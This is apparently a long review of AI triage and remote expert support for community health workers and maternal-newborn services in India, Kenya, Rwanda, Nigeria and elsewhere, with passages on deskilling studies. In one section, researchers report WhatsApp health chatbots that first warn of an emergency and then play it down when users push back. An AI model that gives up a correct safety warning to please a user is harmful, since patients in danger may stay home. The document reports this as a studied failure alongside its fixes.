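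Patients and families can raise the alarm after the worker has gone. Noora Health, a non-profit that trains families in Indian hospitals to care for mothers and newborns, lets them send questions by WhatsApp after they go home. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month, with software that flags possible emergencies. The service can catch a dangerous symptom even if the mother who mentions it doesn't know it is dangerous.

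But she may leave out important details. Messages are short, mix languages and often omit the child's age, which matters because a fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually isn't in an older child. Many families also have no phone, no data or no reason to expect an answer.

### How well language models judge urgency

The most widely quoted result comes from a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which *CARE-Bench* (2026) summarises. In that study, ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home.

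Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the first figure, which comes from four invented cases in 16 versions each, is less reliable than it looks. The researchers ran the basic version of each case through six other leading models. When the models had to pick one of four letters under the original exam-style instructions, they underrated 17% of the emergencies. When they answered in their own words, they underrated 50%, but every one of those answers advised care the same day, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. The researchers did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so it may be worse than the others. Still, a programme should test a tool with the wording and answer format that its workers will use.

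*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026), a test from Nigeria, is closer to frontline work. It has 200 written cases of feverish illness, based on patterns in 1,200 real visits to 19 primary health centres. Each model chose whether to treat the patient at the clinic, refer them that day or refer them immediately.

| Model | Emergencies referred immediately (of 100) | Mild cases kept at the clinic (of 40) |
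|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 38 |

In 77 of 100 emergency cases, the smallest model, which is the cheapest to run on a basic phone or computer, advised referral the same day rather than immediately. It scored 100% on the researchers' earlier, more lenient measure, which counted any referral as safe. Claude caught every emergency but would have referred almost half of the patients whom the clinic could treat. Half of the test cases were emergencies, far more than in a real clinic. In 1,000 visits with 20 emergencies and 980 mild cases, Claude's error rate would lead to about 470 unnecessary referrals.

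Gabriel and Olawuyi then weighted each kind of error by its seriousness. When a missed emergency counted far more than an unnecessary referral, the best strategy was to refer everyone immediately, without any model. When unnecessary referrals counted heavily because hospitals were nearly full, the smallest model did best, despite its 77 errors. With weights in between, Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better than the alternatives. So before choosing a model, a ministry has to decide how many unnecessary referrals it would accept to avoid one missed emergency, and that number will differ between a city and a village a day's travel from hospital.

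Both tests gave the model all the facts in one message, whereas real patients reveal them gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested six models on 475 conversations resembling nurse triage. The models tended to stick to the urgency suggested by the first complaint and made poor use of later information. If a mother mentions a cough first and a convulsion five messages later, the model may still treat the visit as being about a cough.

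### People who play down their symptoms

A chatbot may give a correct warning and then abandon it later in the conversation. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots over more than 5,000 conversation turns: one on hearing in South Africa, one on diabetes and lifestyle in Kenya, and one that screened people for a breathing programme in India. A language model played the user, with a personality and local ways of speaking based on real conversations. In conversations of up to ten exchanges, it mentioned worrying symptoms and then often played them down without adding any medical information.

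The chatbots usually recognised the emergency at first but then backed down. When a simulated woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, the Kenyan chatbot gave the right warning. She then remarked that babies sleep a lot, and it replied that a couple of small movements could be normal. At first it kept to its warning in only 2 of 9 scenarios in which the user played down symptoms. After the team changed the instructions and fixed the surrounding software, it did so in all 9. It then kept to its warning through six objections from a woman with bleeding at 18 weeks, including that she had no pain, that her midwife's appointment was on Thursday and that her partner was at work.

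The South African chatbot improved less. It had told a parent that signs of meningitis might just be an infection clearing up. After the changes, it refused to say the child could wait until morning, but it still never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon.

Some failures came from how the software handled sessions, not from the model's medical judgement. In one conversation, the Kenyan chatbot warned a new mother about her blood pressure, but her polite reply ended the session with the problem unresolved. In another, a woman who wrote about voices telling her to harm her baby was sent to the main menu because the previous escalation had closed the conversation. The team changed the software so that a session can't end while a serious concern is open.

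These results need some caution because two of the researchers work for UserTrace, the company behind the method, and the scenarios changed between rounds. Simulated users may also give in sooner, or argue longer, than frightened people do. But satisfaction surveys would probably miss this fault, since a person who hopes not to need hospital will like being told that she doesn't.

The same thing could happen when a worker types to a chatbot. A family may tell her that a child's convulsion was just shivering, or she may be tired and facing a long trip to the facility, and either could lead her to play down the sign to the chatbot. A danger-sign rule should therefore trigger when the sign is first mentioned and stay in force until someone with more training has reviewed it.

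### Signs that never reach the note

Many software triggers rely only on what the worker records. If she doesn't lift a child's shirt, she won't see that the chest is pulling in, and she will record only a cough and a temperature. A child with a simple cold may have the same record. The software then has to give both children the same answer, so a better model can't solve the problem.

*An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* reports a trial in Burkina Faso in which health workers in districts without an electronic protocol identified 14 of the 25 children who had at least one danger sign. Software relying on those workers' notes could therefore have flagged only about 56% of the children even if it read the notes perfectly, and about 53% if it caught 95% of the recorded signs. Where workers used the electronic protocol, which takes them through the assessment step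 by step, they identified 12 of 16. That may be an improvement, but the numbers are too small to tell.

Software can at least react when information is missing, as Penda's tool does with vital signs. A required field for chest indrawing would work the same way and might remind the worker to look for it. But she could enter "no" without looking, just as some nurse-midwives in Rajasthan entered the same blood pressure for every patient.

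Other triggers don't depend on the note. A worker can call because she is worried, and a family can call because the child is getting worse. A return visit on a fixed day, like the day-five check in Rwanda, gets a sick child seen again even if nobody noticed anything the first time, though five days is too late for some children. A sensor that sends oxygen readings straight to the record would avoid typing errors, but the worker would still have to put it on the child's finger.

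### Combining rules with a model

Fixed rules are predictable, but they work only when symptoms are entered in a standard form. A language model can interpret a misspelt message in mixed Hindi and English, but it can also change its answer under pressure.

Noora Health's new system, which Jagga and colleagues call TRACE, uses a model to translate each message into English and pick out symptoms from a list of 184 that clinicians wrote, along with facts such as the stage of pregnancy. It then applies 231 rules, also written by clinicians, to determine whether the message is an emergency. Some rules need only one symptom, such as a seizure, while others need a combination. For example, burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only with fever, and reduced movement of the baby only after the first three months.

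The researchers compared this with two simpler designs on 427 real messages, 147 of which clinicians had labelled as emergencies. The counts below come from the published rates.

| Design | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 64 | 44 |
| Model decides, using the clinicians' rules | 123 | 24 | 87 |
| Model finds the symptoms, rules decide | 119 | 28 | 73 |

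Most of the improvement came from writing down how clinicians decide, which nobody at Noora Health had done before. Whether the model or a rule engine then applied the rules made no clear difference to accuracy. Using a separate rule engine, however, lets staff find out why the system made a mistake. It missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167, for example, because the rule covered only women already registered as high-risk. Clinicians can widen such a rule themselves without changing the model's instructions, and they added 48 rules in the first few months.

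Even so, the system missed almost one emergency in five in the test. Part of the difficulty is that the two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed on only 83% of them. In the test, 38% of flags were false alarms. In real use, the system flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages, and nurses marked 17.8% of those flags as unnecessary. The rate may be lower in real use because ordinary messages are easier to judge than those in the test, or because busy nurses don't correct every false alarm. The nurses did not report more missed emergencies than before, but they can report only those they notice.

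Another Indian project, *MATRI* (2026), checks each message for high-risk symptoms before its chatbot answers and sends dangerous ones to a reply that experts wrote in advance, so the chatbot cannot discourage the user from going to hospital. Mittal and colleagues were also adding fixed checks for the most serious signs that do not depend on the model. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* argues that programmes should state and test escalation thresholds explicitly, which is much easier to do with rules than with a model's general judgement.

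The safest way to combine rules and a model for frontline workers is probably to let either one start an escalation and neither cancel the other's. Suppose each catches 80% of serious cases and wrongly flags 5% of other visits, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 visits with 20 serious cases, either one alone catches 16 and raises 49 false alarms. Together they catch about 19 and raise about 96 false alarms. If both miss the same patients because the worker never recorded the warning sign, adding the model raises more false alarms without catching more serious cases.

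Programmes also have to keep testing the combination. Mittal and colleagues warn that their fixes need rechecking whenever the underlying model changes. With a design like TRACE, an update can change how the system reads a message but not which symptoms count as an emergency, so staff can concentrate on checking that it still identifies symptoms correctly.

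## Who answers, and what happens when nobody does?

Among systems with published figures, the wait for a human answer ranges from about a minute to more than two days. The fastest system has clinical staff on duty around the clock, while the slowest relied on nurses who already had a full day's work. Even a quick answer often leads to a referral, and in a typical study about a third of referred patients never reach the facility.

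### Nurses who answer between other duties

ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot that uses official Indian health manuals to answer ASHAs' questions in Hindi. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024, *ASHABot*) tested it for 107 days in Rajasthan with 20 ASHAs and 15 auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months of training.

When an ASHA sends a question, the software searches the manuals and GPT-4 writes an answer from the results. If the search finds nothing suitable, the bot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to several nurse-midwives. GPT-4 compares their replies. Once at least three agree, the bot sends the ASHA their answer; otherwise it forwards the question to more nurse-midwives. Doctors on the research team approve any new answer before the bot can use it again.

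The bot answered 84% of the ASHAs' 1,612 clinical questions itself and passed the other 264 to nurse-midwives. They accepted 1,491 of the 6,915 requests it sent them, and only 19 of the 264 questions reached a consensus. A nurse-midwife took 31 hours to reply on average, and a consensus answer took 59 hours, by which time the ASHA had usually found an answer elsewhere. A few very long delays inflated these averages, so the typical wait was probably shorter. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* reports that the nurses' answers come back "within hours" in a service that has grown to 869 ASHAs, but gives no measurements.

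The nurse-midwives had no pay or set time for this work, and none of them replied after 5 p.m. Some ignored a question rather than put on record that they didn't know the answer. Others needed more information but had no way to ask for it in the system, for example when an ASHA asked about a dose without saying whether the patient was a mother or a newborn.

The three-reply rule made the problem worse. It reasonably protects against one nurse-midwife's mistake, but questions received only 2.3 replies on average. A single nurse or doctor with paid hours for the job would probably have answered far more questions.

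The ASHAs had to decide for themselves what to do when they got no answer. One who had given infants too much iron syrup asked a more senior health officer, who told her an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another asked the bot three times which hospitals offered free treatment under a government scheme, then sent patients to the two she already knew.

### A help desk with nurses on duty day and night

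PROMPTS is a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers, run by the Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked during a trial. Software gave each message a topic and a priority, and replied automatically to about 86% of them. The rest went to clinical staff, who answered high-priority messages within one minute. The users of PROMPTS are patients, but a programme could route workers' questions in the same way.

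Jacaranda now uses AI to write the replies, but urgent messages go to the help desk first. According to Citizen Digital's *PROMPTS*, the staff then write back, or phone the mother and refer her to hospital, and call again two days after her treatment. For other messages, a second AI tool scores each draft, and the mother gets it only if the score passes 90%.

The nurses have very little time for each message. The Rockefeller Foundation puts the volume at 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day, of which AI answers about 70% and about a dozen nurses handle the rest. That leaves 3,000 to 3,600 messages a day, or 250 to 300 per nurse even if all twelve worked every day. Over an eight-hour shift, each message would get less than two minutes. That is enough time for a short text but not for many phone calls, so the service depends on the software to identify urgent messages correctly.

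Vatsa and colleagues tested PROMPTS with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities. Women at the facilities that offered it knew more about pregnancy and newborn care, prepared better for birth and went to more routine appointments, but the gains were small (0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations). The trial found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs, with an interval from 0.01 standard deviations worse to 0.08 better. The women reported all of this by phone, and the trial didn't test the help desk separately from the reminders and advice. There is still no clear evidence that a fast answering service gets more sick women to a clinic.

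### Doctors and nurses by telephone

When Covid-19 reached Uganda, a group working with the health ministry opened a free phone line for about 3,500 community health workers. Four nurses and two clinical officers staffed it, and in the first two weeks they contacted every worker to explain the service. Workers made 35,553 calls in just over 15 months, about 76 a day, and 82% of them used the line at least once (Kok, Terra and colleagues, 2023, *Using telehealth to support community health workers in Uganda during COVID-19*).

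One person answered the line for almost 600 workers, far more than any national programme assigns to one supervisor. This was possible because the average worker called only about once every six or seven weeks, and some of those calls were about supplies or meetings. The line was also closed at night and for part of the weekend, about 40% of the week.

*Implementation of a referral and expert advice call Center* (Oduro-Mensah, Agyepong and colleagues, 2021) describes a call centre in Accra, Ghana, that gave expert advice to staff caring for mothers and newborns. It had money for only 12 hours a day, so it operated at night, when clinics most needed specialist help. A midwife or nurse took each call and transferred it to one of seven experts, including obstetricians and paediatricians, then rang the clinic back within 15 minutes to hear what had happened. If the patient needed to move, the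 centre looked for a hospital bed and an ambulance.

In its first 17 months the centre took 372 calls, fewer than one a night, and 93% were for help with a referral. It found beds for 81% of referrals, and the ambulance service could meet 61% of requests. Then the hospitals and clinics that had promised to pay the running costs stopped paying, and the phone company disconnected the lines. The government provided free replacement phones, but these couldn't transfer calls, so the expert advice ended while the referral service continued.

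Ghana also has 24-hour call centres for community-level staff, expanded from a 2011 pilot. *Beyond individual barriers and facilitators* credits them with helping community health workers resolve cases locally. Newer figures suggest that few cases are resolved locally. *Role of telemedicine in bridging the healthcare gap* (Letsa, Oppong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,411 consultations over two years between 14 small facilities and a regional hospital in Hohoe. Of these consultations, 89% ended in referral to a higher facility and only 2.7% ended without any referral. About 25 patients died, some before a referral could start.

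Staff in Hohoe may have called mainly after deciding to refer the patient. If so, the line was still useful, because it let the hospital prepare and gave the clinic steps to take in the meantime. But such a line is likely to cut referrals less than its funders hope.

### A slower loop in Texas

The route with the best evidence on patients' health is much slower and doesn't use AI. *Structured Telehealth Community Health Worker–Clinician Feedback and Diabetes Outcomes* (Vaughan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 257 low-income, uninsured Hispanic adults with type 2 diabetes at three Texas clinics. Half received usual care, which included a clinician visit every three months. The other half also had group classes and remote coaching from community health workers, who had remote mentoring from experts. The workers passed patients' concerns to clinicians through a structured feedback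 loop.

After 12 months, HbA1c had fallen by 1.0 percentage point more in the group with the workers (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.5), and LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, by about 30 mg/dL more. Patients in this group were also more likely to have the recommended foot examination (by 19 percentage points) and urine test for kidney damage (by 16 points).

The workers addressed 490 concerns through the loop, or 87.2% of those that patients raised. They left about 72, roughly one in eight, unaddressed. The count covers only concerns that somebody raised, so it doesn't measure how many problems went unnoticed.

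The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the loop, because the same patients also got classes and coaching. An earlier test of the loop suggests what it may contribute. In *Implementation and Evaluation of a mHealth-Based Community Health Worker Feedback Loop*, Vaughan, Cardenas and colleagues classified 433 issues, of which the workers resolved 92%. Nearly half concerned supplies or access to medicine, and 23% concerned physical health. Many patients may therefore have needed a refill more than a medical opinion, and a worker can often arrange a refill without waiting for an expert.

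In another study in Houston, workers reported to doctors once a week but dealt with acute problems, such as very high or low blood sugar, immediately (*Evaluating the Impact of Telehealth-Based, Diabetes Medication Training for Community Health Workers*). This could work well for the slow-moving illnesses that lay workers treat in Lesotho. The workload would be harder to copy, since each Houston worker had only three to five patients to contact.

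### Can AI answer in the expert's place?

On written questions, the best models already do better than the clinicians who would probably staff an advice line. In the Rwandan comparison described earlier, Rutunda and colleagues had 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses answer the workers' questions alongside the five models. Six senior doctors then rated a random subset of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as whether the answer left out anything important and how likely it was to cause harm. The final ratings cover 506 of the 5,609 questions, after the researchers dropped 18 on which the raters couldn't agree.

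Gemini-2 and GPT-4o both averaged about 4.5. The general practitioners averaged 0.83 points lower than Gemini-2, and all five models outscored the clinicians. Part of the gap came from answer length. The general practitioners' shorter replies scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. In Kinyarwanda, the models' scores dropped by about 0.15 points and one model produced nothing usable, but the other four still outscored the clinicians.

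The researchers paid $5.43 for each general practitioner's answer and $3.80 for each nurse's. A model's answer cost less than half a cent. The clinicians' fees were probably higher than a health service would pay, but no realistic fee would be as low as the model's cost.

These results leave several things untested:

1. **Incomplete questions.** The workers had a day's training in how to present a case, and nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions they submitted, including those with too little information for a sound reply. Many real questions are more like the one about a dose that didn't say who the patient was. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* warns that models may be unsafe with incomplete or unstructured information.
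2. **Follow-up questions.** Each answer was a single written reply. A nurse on the phone can ask the worker to count the child's breaths again.
3. **The hard cases.** Where a chatbot answers first, the expert gets only the questions that it couldn't answer or that a rule flagged. An average over all questions says little about whether a model or a doctor does better on those.
4. **What happened next.** The study didn't measure whether workers would follow the advice or whether patients would recover.

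A model can also have the right facts and give the wrong advice. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that in the ChatGPT Health test described earlier, the tool often identified a dangerous finding in its explanation but still reassured the patient. A programme cannot rely on a model alone to decide which messages need a person. *MATRI*, the Indian chatbot for mothers, caught 88.5% of emergencies in a 150-message test, missing about one in nine.

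Having a person check every AI answer would be too expensive. Rutunda and colleagues paid their raters $9.17 per assessment. They estimate that, even at a tenth of that price, checking one question per working day from each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

It therefore seems reasonable to let AI answer factual questions, such as those about a vaccine schedule or a contraceptive's side effects, and to leave danger signs, missing information and cases in which the worker is still worried after reading the answer to people. AI can also help the people who answer. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers in Nigeria wrote more accurate and complete replies to patients' questions with ChatGPT's help.

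### How many referred patients arrive

Even when the answer is to refer a patient, the patient may not reach the facility. In six studies covered by the malaria review, a median of 67% of referred patients got there, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 55% to 86%.

The share of referred patients who arrive seems to depend on both distance and how ill the patient looks. In a South African city settlement, 104 of 110 mothers interviewed had taken their baby to the facility (*Assessment of the uptake of neonatal and young infant referrals*). Ten other mothers denied that anyone had referred them, and counting them as failures lowers the rate from 95% to 87%. But *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral* reports that fewer than half of referred children in Uganda arrived. Workers had referred most of these children for a fever with a negative malaria test,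 and in Sierra Leone only 1% of that group went. Most of the Ugandan families who did not go treated the child at home or went to a drug shop or private clinic.

Losses at each step compound. If workers refer 78% of children with a recorded danger sign, as in the Ugandan records described earlier, and 67% of those arrive, only 52% of the children reach a facility. Families probably follow through on a referral more often when the child is obviously ill. If 90% arrived, as with severe malaria in Sierra Leone, the figure would be 70%.

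Only two studies in the malaria review tested ways to improve referral, so there is little evidence on how to raise the share of referred patients who go. Providing transport is an obvious option. A Ugandan call centre with an ambulance app received 2,911 referral calls about mothers and newborns and sent an ambulance for 84% of them, compared with 61% in Accra (*Digital Health Interventions in Emergency Obstetric and Newborn Care Services*). These figures don't show whether patients arrived in time, but an ambulance removes one common reason for staying at home. The Ugandan study of referred children also recommends that workers visit the family afterwards, which would at least show who hadn't gone while there was still time to try again.

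The facility to which patients are referred must also be open. *Mobile consulting as an option for delivering healthcare services in low-resource settings* describes a midnight call in Nigeria in which a health worker advised a neighbour's family about diarrhoea and sent them to a nearby hospital. The hospital was locked and had no doctor or nurse on site. The family phoned her again, and she told them to keep giving the rehydration solution.

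### When no expert replies

A programme has to decide in advance what a worker should do when nobody answers, or many workers will wait. The main options are to refer the patient, give a first dose of treatment and refer, or wait and look again. No trial seems to have compared them, but a simple calculation can help show when referral is the better choice.

Let p be the chance that the patient is seriously ill, H the harm of keeping a seriously ill patient at home, and C the cost of an unnecessary trip. Staying at home has an expected cost of p × H, and referral has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Referral is therefore better when

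p > C / (C + H).

If the harm is 50 times the cost of the trip, the worker should refer when the chance of serious illness is above about 2%. If the facility is far enough away that the trip costs five times as much, the threshold rises to about 9%. For patients with danger signs, the chance will usually be above both thresholds. Even in the earlier example of a trigger with many false alarms, about 16% of the flagged patients were seriously ill. So distance should rarely change whether a patient with a danger sign goes to the facility, though it should change what the worker does before the patient leaves.

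In doubtful cases, a long trip costs the family more, but living far away also makes staying at home more dangerous, because a child who gets worse at night is further from help. A remote worker who keeps such a child at home therefore needs to see her again within hours.

The defaults below follow this reasoning. The time limits are illustrative, and a programme's own clinicians should set them.

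| Situation | Facility within about an hour | Facility many hours away, or no transport until morning |
|---|---|---|
| Danger sign | Send the patient at once and call on the way | Give the first dose that the protocol allows, then send the patient by the first transport; check often until then and keep calling |
| Worrying, but no danger sign | Wait 15 minutes for a reply, then refer the same day | Call the next person on the list; after an hour, give only treatment the protocol allows, look again that evening and the next morning, and refer if the patient is no better |
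| Routine question | Wait until the next working day and start no new drug | Same |

In the Ugandan study of referred children, those who had received treatment before leaving were less likely to complete the referral, perhaps because they seemed better for a while. A child with hours to travel should still get the first dose, but the worker should tell the family that it is only a stopgap, and check the next day that they went. She also needs practice in giving it. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, only 1 of 14 children with danger signs got the correct treatment before referral from workers with the ordinary materials, compared with 10 of 23 from workers with the simpler tool (*Testing a simplified tool and training package*).

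Software can supply part of the default, especially if it works without a signal. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a tool for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs on the device. It is instructed to give the first steps of care before advising referral, and never to advise referral alone when the nurse could do something now. This suits nurse-midwives, who can already prescribe, but for ASHAs the first steps would have to match their small kit of medicines.

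Automatic replies can also cover the hours when nobody is on duty. In a podcast from Dimagi, a health software company, Jacaranda's leaders discuss using them for danger-sign questions that arrive in the middle of the night. A reply to a worker could name the nearest open facility and tell her what to do before the patient leaves. Meanwhile, the software could keep calling the next person on the list, so somebody phones the family in the morning even if the worker has gone to bed.

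## Do workers lose skills when the AI is always there?

When no supervisor answers and the software is down, the patient depends on what the worker can do alone. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI advice weakens that ability in frontline workers. The nearest evidence comes from bowel specialists. One study found a marked drop in their unaided performance after AI was introduced, but two later studies found no drop. In short experiments outside medicine, people who took answers from an AI usually did worse without it afterwards.

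AI could change a worker's skills in three ways. An experienced clinical officer may lose an ability she once had, which is called skill decay. A new officer who has had the tool since her first day may never acquire that ability. Either may also improve, because the tool points out mistakes while the patient is still in the room. The first two problems need different remedies, because a refresher can restore a lost skill but can't replace initial training.

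### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) tracked this share at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did much of their work without it.

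The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, while the doctors got used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. On days with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than before AI. They found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before, so the missed growths were probably mostly the less dangerous ones.

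### What critics said

The most serious objection is that the doctors' workload rose. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, suggests that tired or hurried doctors could explain the drop. The busier schedule began at almost the same time as the AI, so no statistical adjustment can fully separate their effects.

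Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may instead have changed their habits. A missed growth is equally bad for the patient either way, but a doctor can probably correct a habit much faster than relearn a skill.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Detection fell most in the centres where it started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be partly chance, since an unusually high first result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

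In a letter in the same journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but dispute that it is necessarily bad. They argue that people who hand a task to a reliable tool practise it less and turn their attention to other things, and that this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues reply that they meant the study to generate hypotheses, and call for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

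If this skill loss is real, it would also distort trials of AI. A control group of doctors who have lost some skill through using AI on other days would make the software look better than it is. Penda's randomised trial could have overstated the benefit of AI Consult in this way, since many officers in its control group had probably used the tool before and may have come to depend on it.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

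*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half the examination rooms.

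| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53 |
| When the researchers measured unaided work | On days without AI, while doctors used it on other days | After the AI had gone | In rooms without AI, while doctors used it in other rooms |
| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after | No decline over three years |
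| Main weakness | Workload nearly doubled | Some doctors did few examinations in the last phase | One centre, and skills may have improved with time anyway |

(The Norwegian figures count polyps of at least 5 mm, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.)

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant after adjustment. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial is therefore somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss large enough to matter.

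Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. People may look less carefully on days without AI while they still have it on other days, and recover once it is gone. The Japanese result doesn't fit this explanation well, because those doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI. Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and they suspect that the software draws attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that there were only 47 such cancers and that the two groups of patients probably differed.

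There is a little evidence that doctors learn from working with AI. In Japan, the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in the rooms without AI, though they might have done so anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but the study compared only six doctors, using old records. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations while they had AI, but after adjustment most of that gain disappeared once the AI was removed, so it seems to have depended on the software.

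### Short experiments on unaided performance

Experiments outside medicine can randomly assign people to use AI, which the colonoscopy studies did not do with doctors. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people. In the better designed of the two that tested arithmetic, people worked on three easy fraction problems alone, then 11 harder ones with or without a chatbot, then three more alone. On the last three, the chatbot group got 71% right and the other group got 77%. An earlier version of this experiment found a wider gap (57% against 74%), but its rules for excluding people probably left more weak participants in the chatbot group.

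The kind of help people asked for seems to matter a great deal. Those who said they mainly asked the chatbot for answers got 65% right on the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the people without AI. People chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may just have been more motivated, although the groups had scored about equally on the first three problems.

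The session lasted about 15 minutes, pay did not depend on correct answers, and the chatbot disappeared without warning. Some of the drop may therefore reflect annoyance or lack of effort, and a worker treating a sick child has much more reason to try.

Other experiments have found effects in both directions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes two. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz. In the other, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test and kept most of the gain a week later. Those who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

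A trial by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), provides stronger evidence that design matters. High-school students with an unrestricted chatbot did better than the control group in maths practice, but worse once the chatbot was taken away. A version built to guide students towards the answer largely avoided this harm. The researchers chose which tool each student got, so keenness can't explain the difference.

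Good work with AI is also a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, and their scores with the AI overestimated how they would do alone. A clinic that judges its officers only by their AI-assisted notes would likewise overestimate what they can do without it.

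Most of these people were learning something new, so the experiments are better evidence about failing to acquire a skill than about losing an old one. They seem most relevant to a clinical officer in her first year or to an ASHA whose training includes a chatbot from the start.

### Rare skills fade without any AI

Frontline workers already lose skills they seldom use. The best-studied example is helping a newborn who doesn't breathe. *Cohort study of neonatal resuscitation skill retention in frontline healthcare facilities*, from Bihar, India, estimates that 5% to 10% of newborns need some help to start breathing, and fewer need air from a bag and mask. A midwife at a small clinic may go months without using the mask.

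In *Helping Babies Breathe (HBB) training*, Bang, Patel and colleagues (2016) trained 835 birth attendants in India and Kenya on a mannequin, which only 5% could ventilate correctly before the course. In *Structured on-the-job training to improve retention of newborn resuscitation skills*, Drake, Bishanga and colleagues (2019) tested 8,391 Tanzanian health workers after a one-day version of the course and again a few weeks later. *Knowledge, skills and competency retention among health workers* reports a similar follow-up in South Sudan.

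| Training | Earlier result | Later result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Kenya | 99% passed | 81% passed | 6.7 months on average |
| Tanzania, workers told to practise | Average score 80.5% | 70.7% | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Tanzania, structured practice at work | Average score 81.3% | 77.6% | 4 to 6 weeks |
| South Sudan | Average score 94.5%, three months after training | 77% | 9 months |

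The skill loss in India and Kenya is striking because the programme called for daily practice and a full-day quality visit every month. Many workers evidently didn't keep up the practice, and Bang and colleagues report that doctors complied less than nurses.

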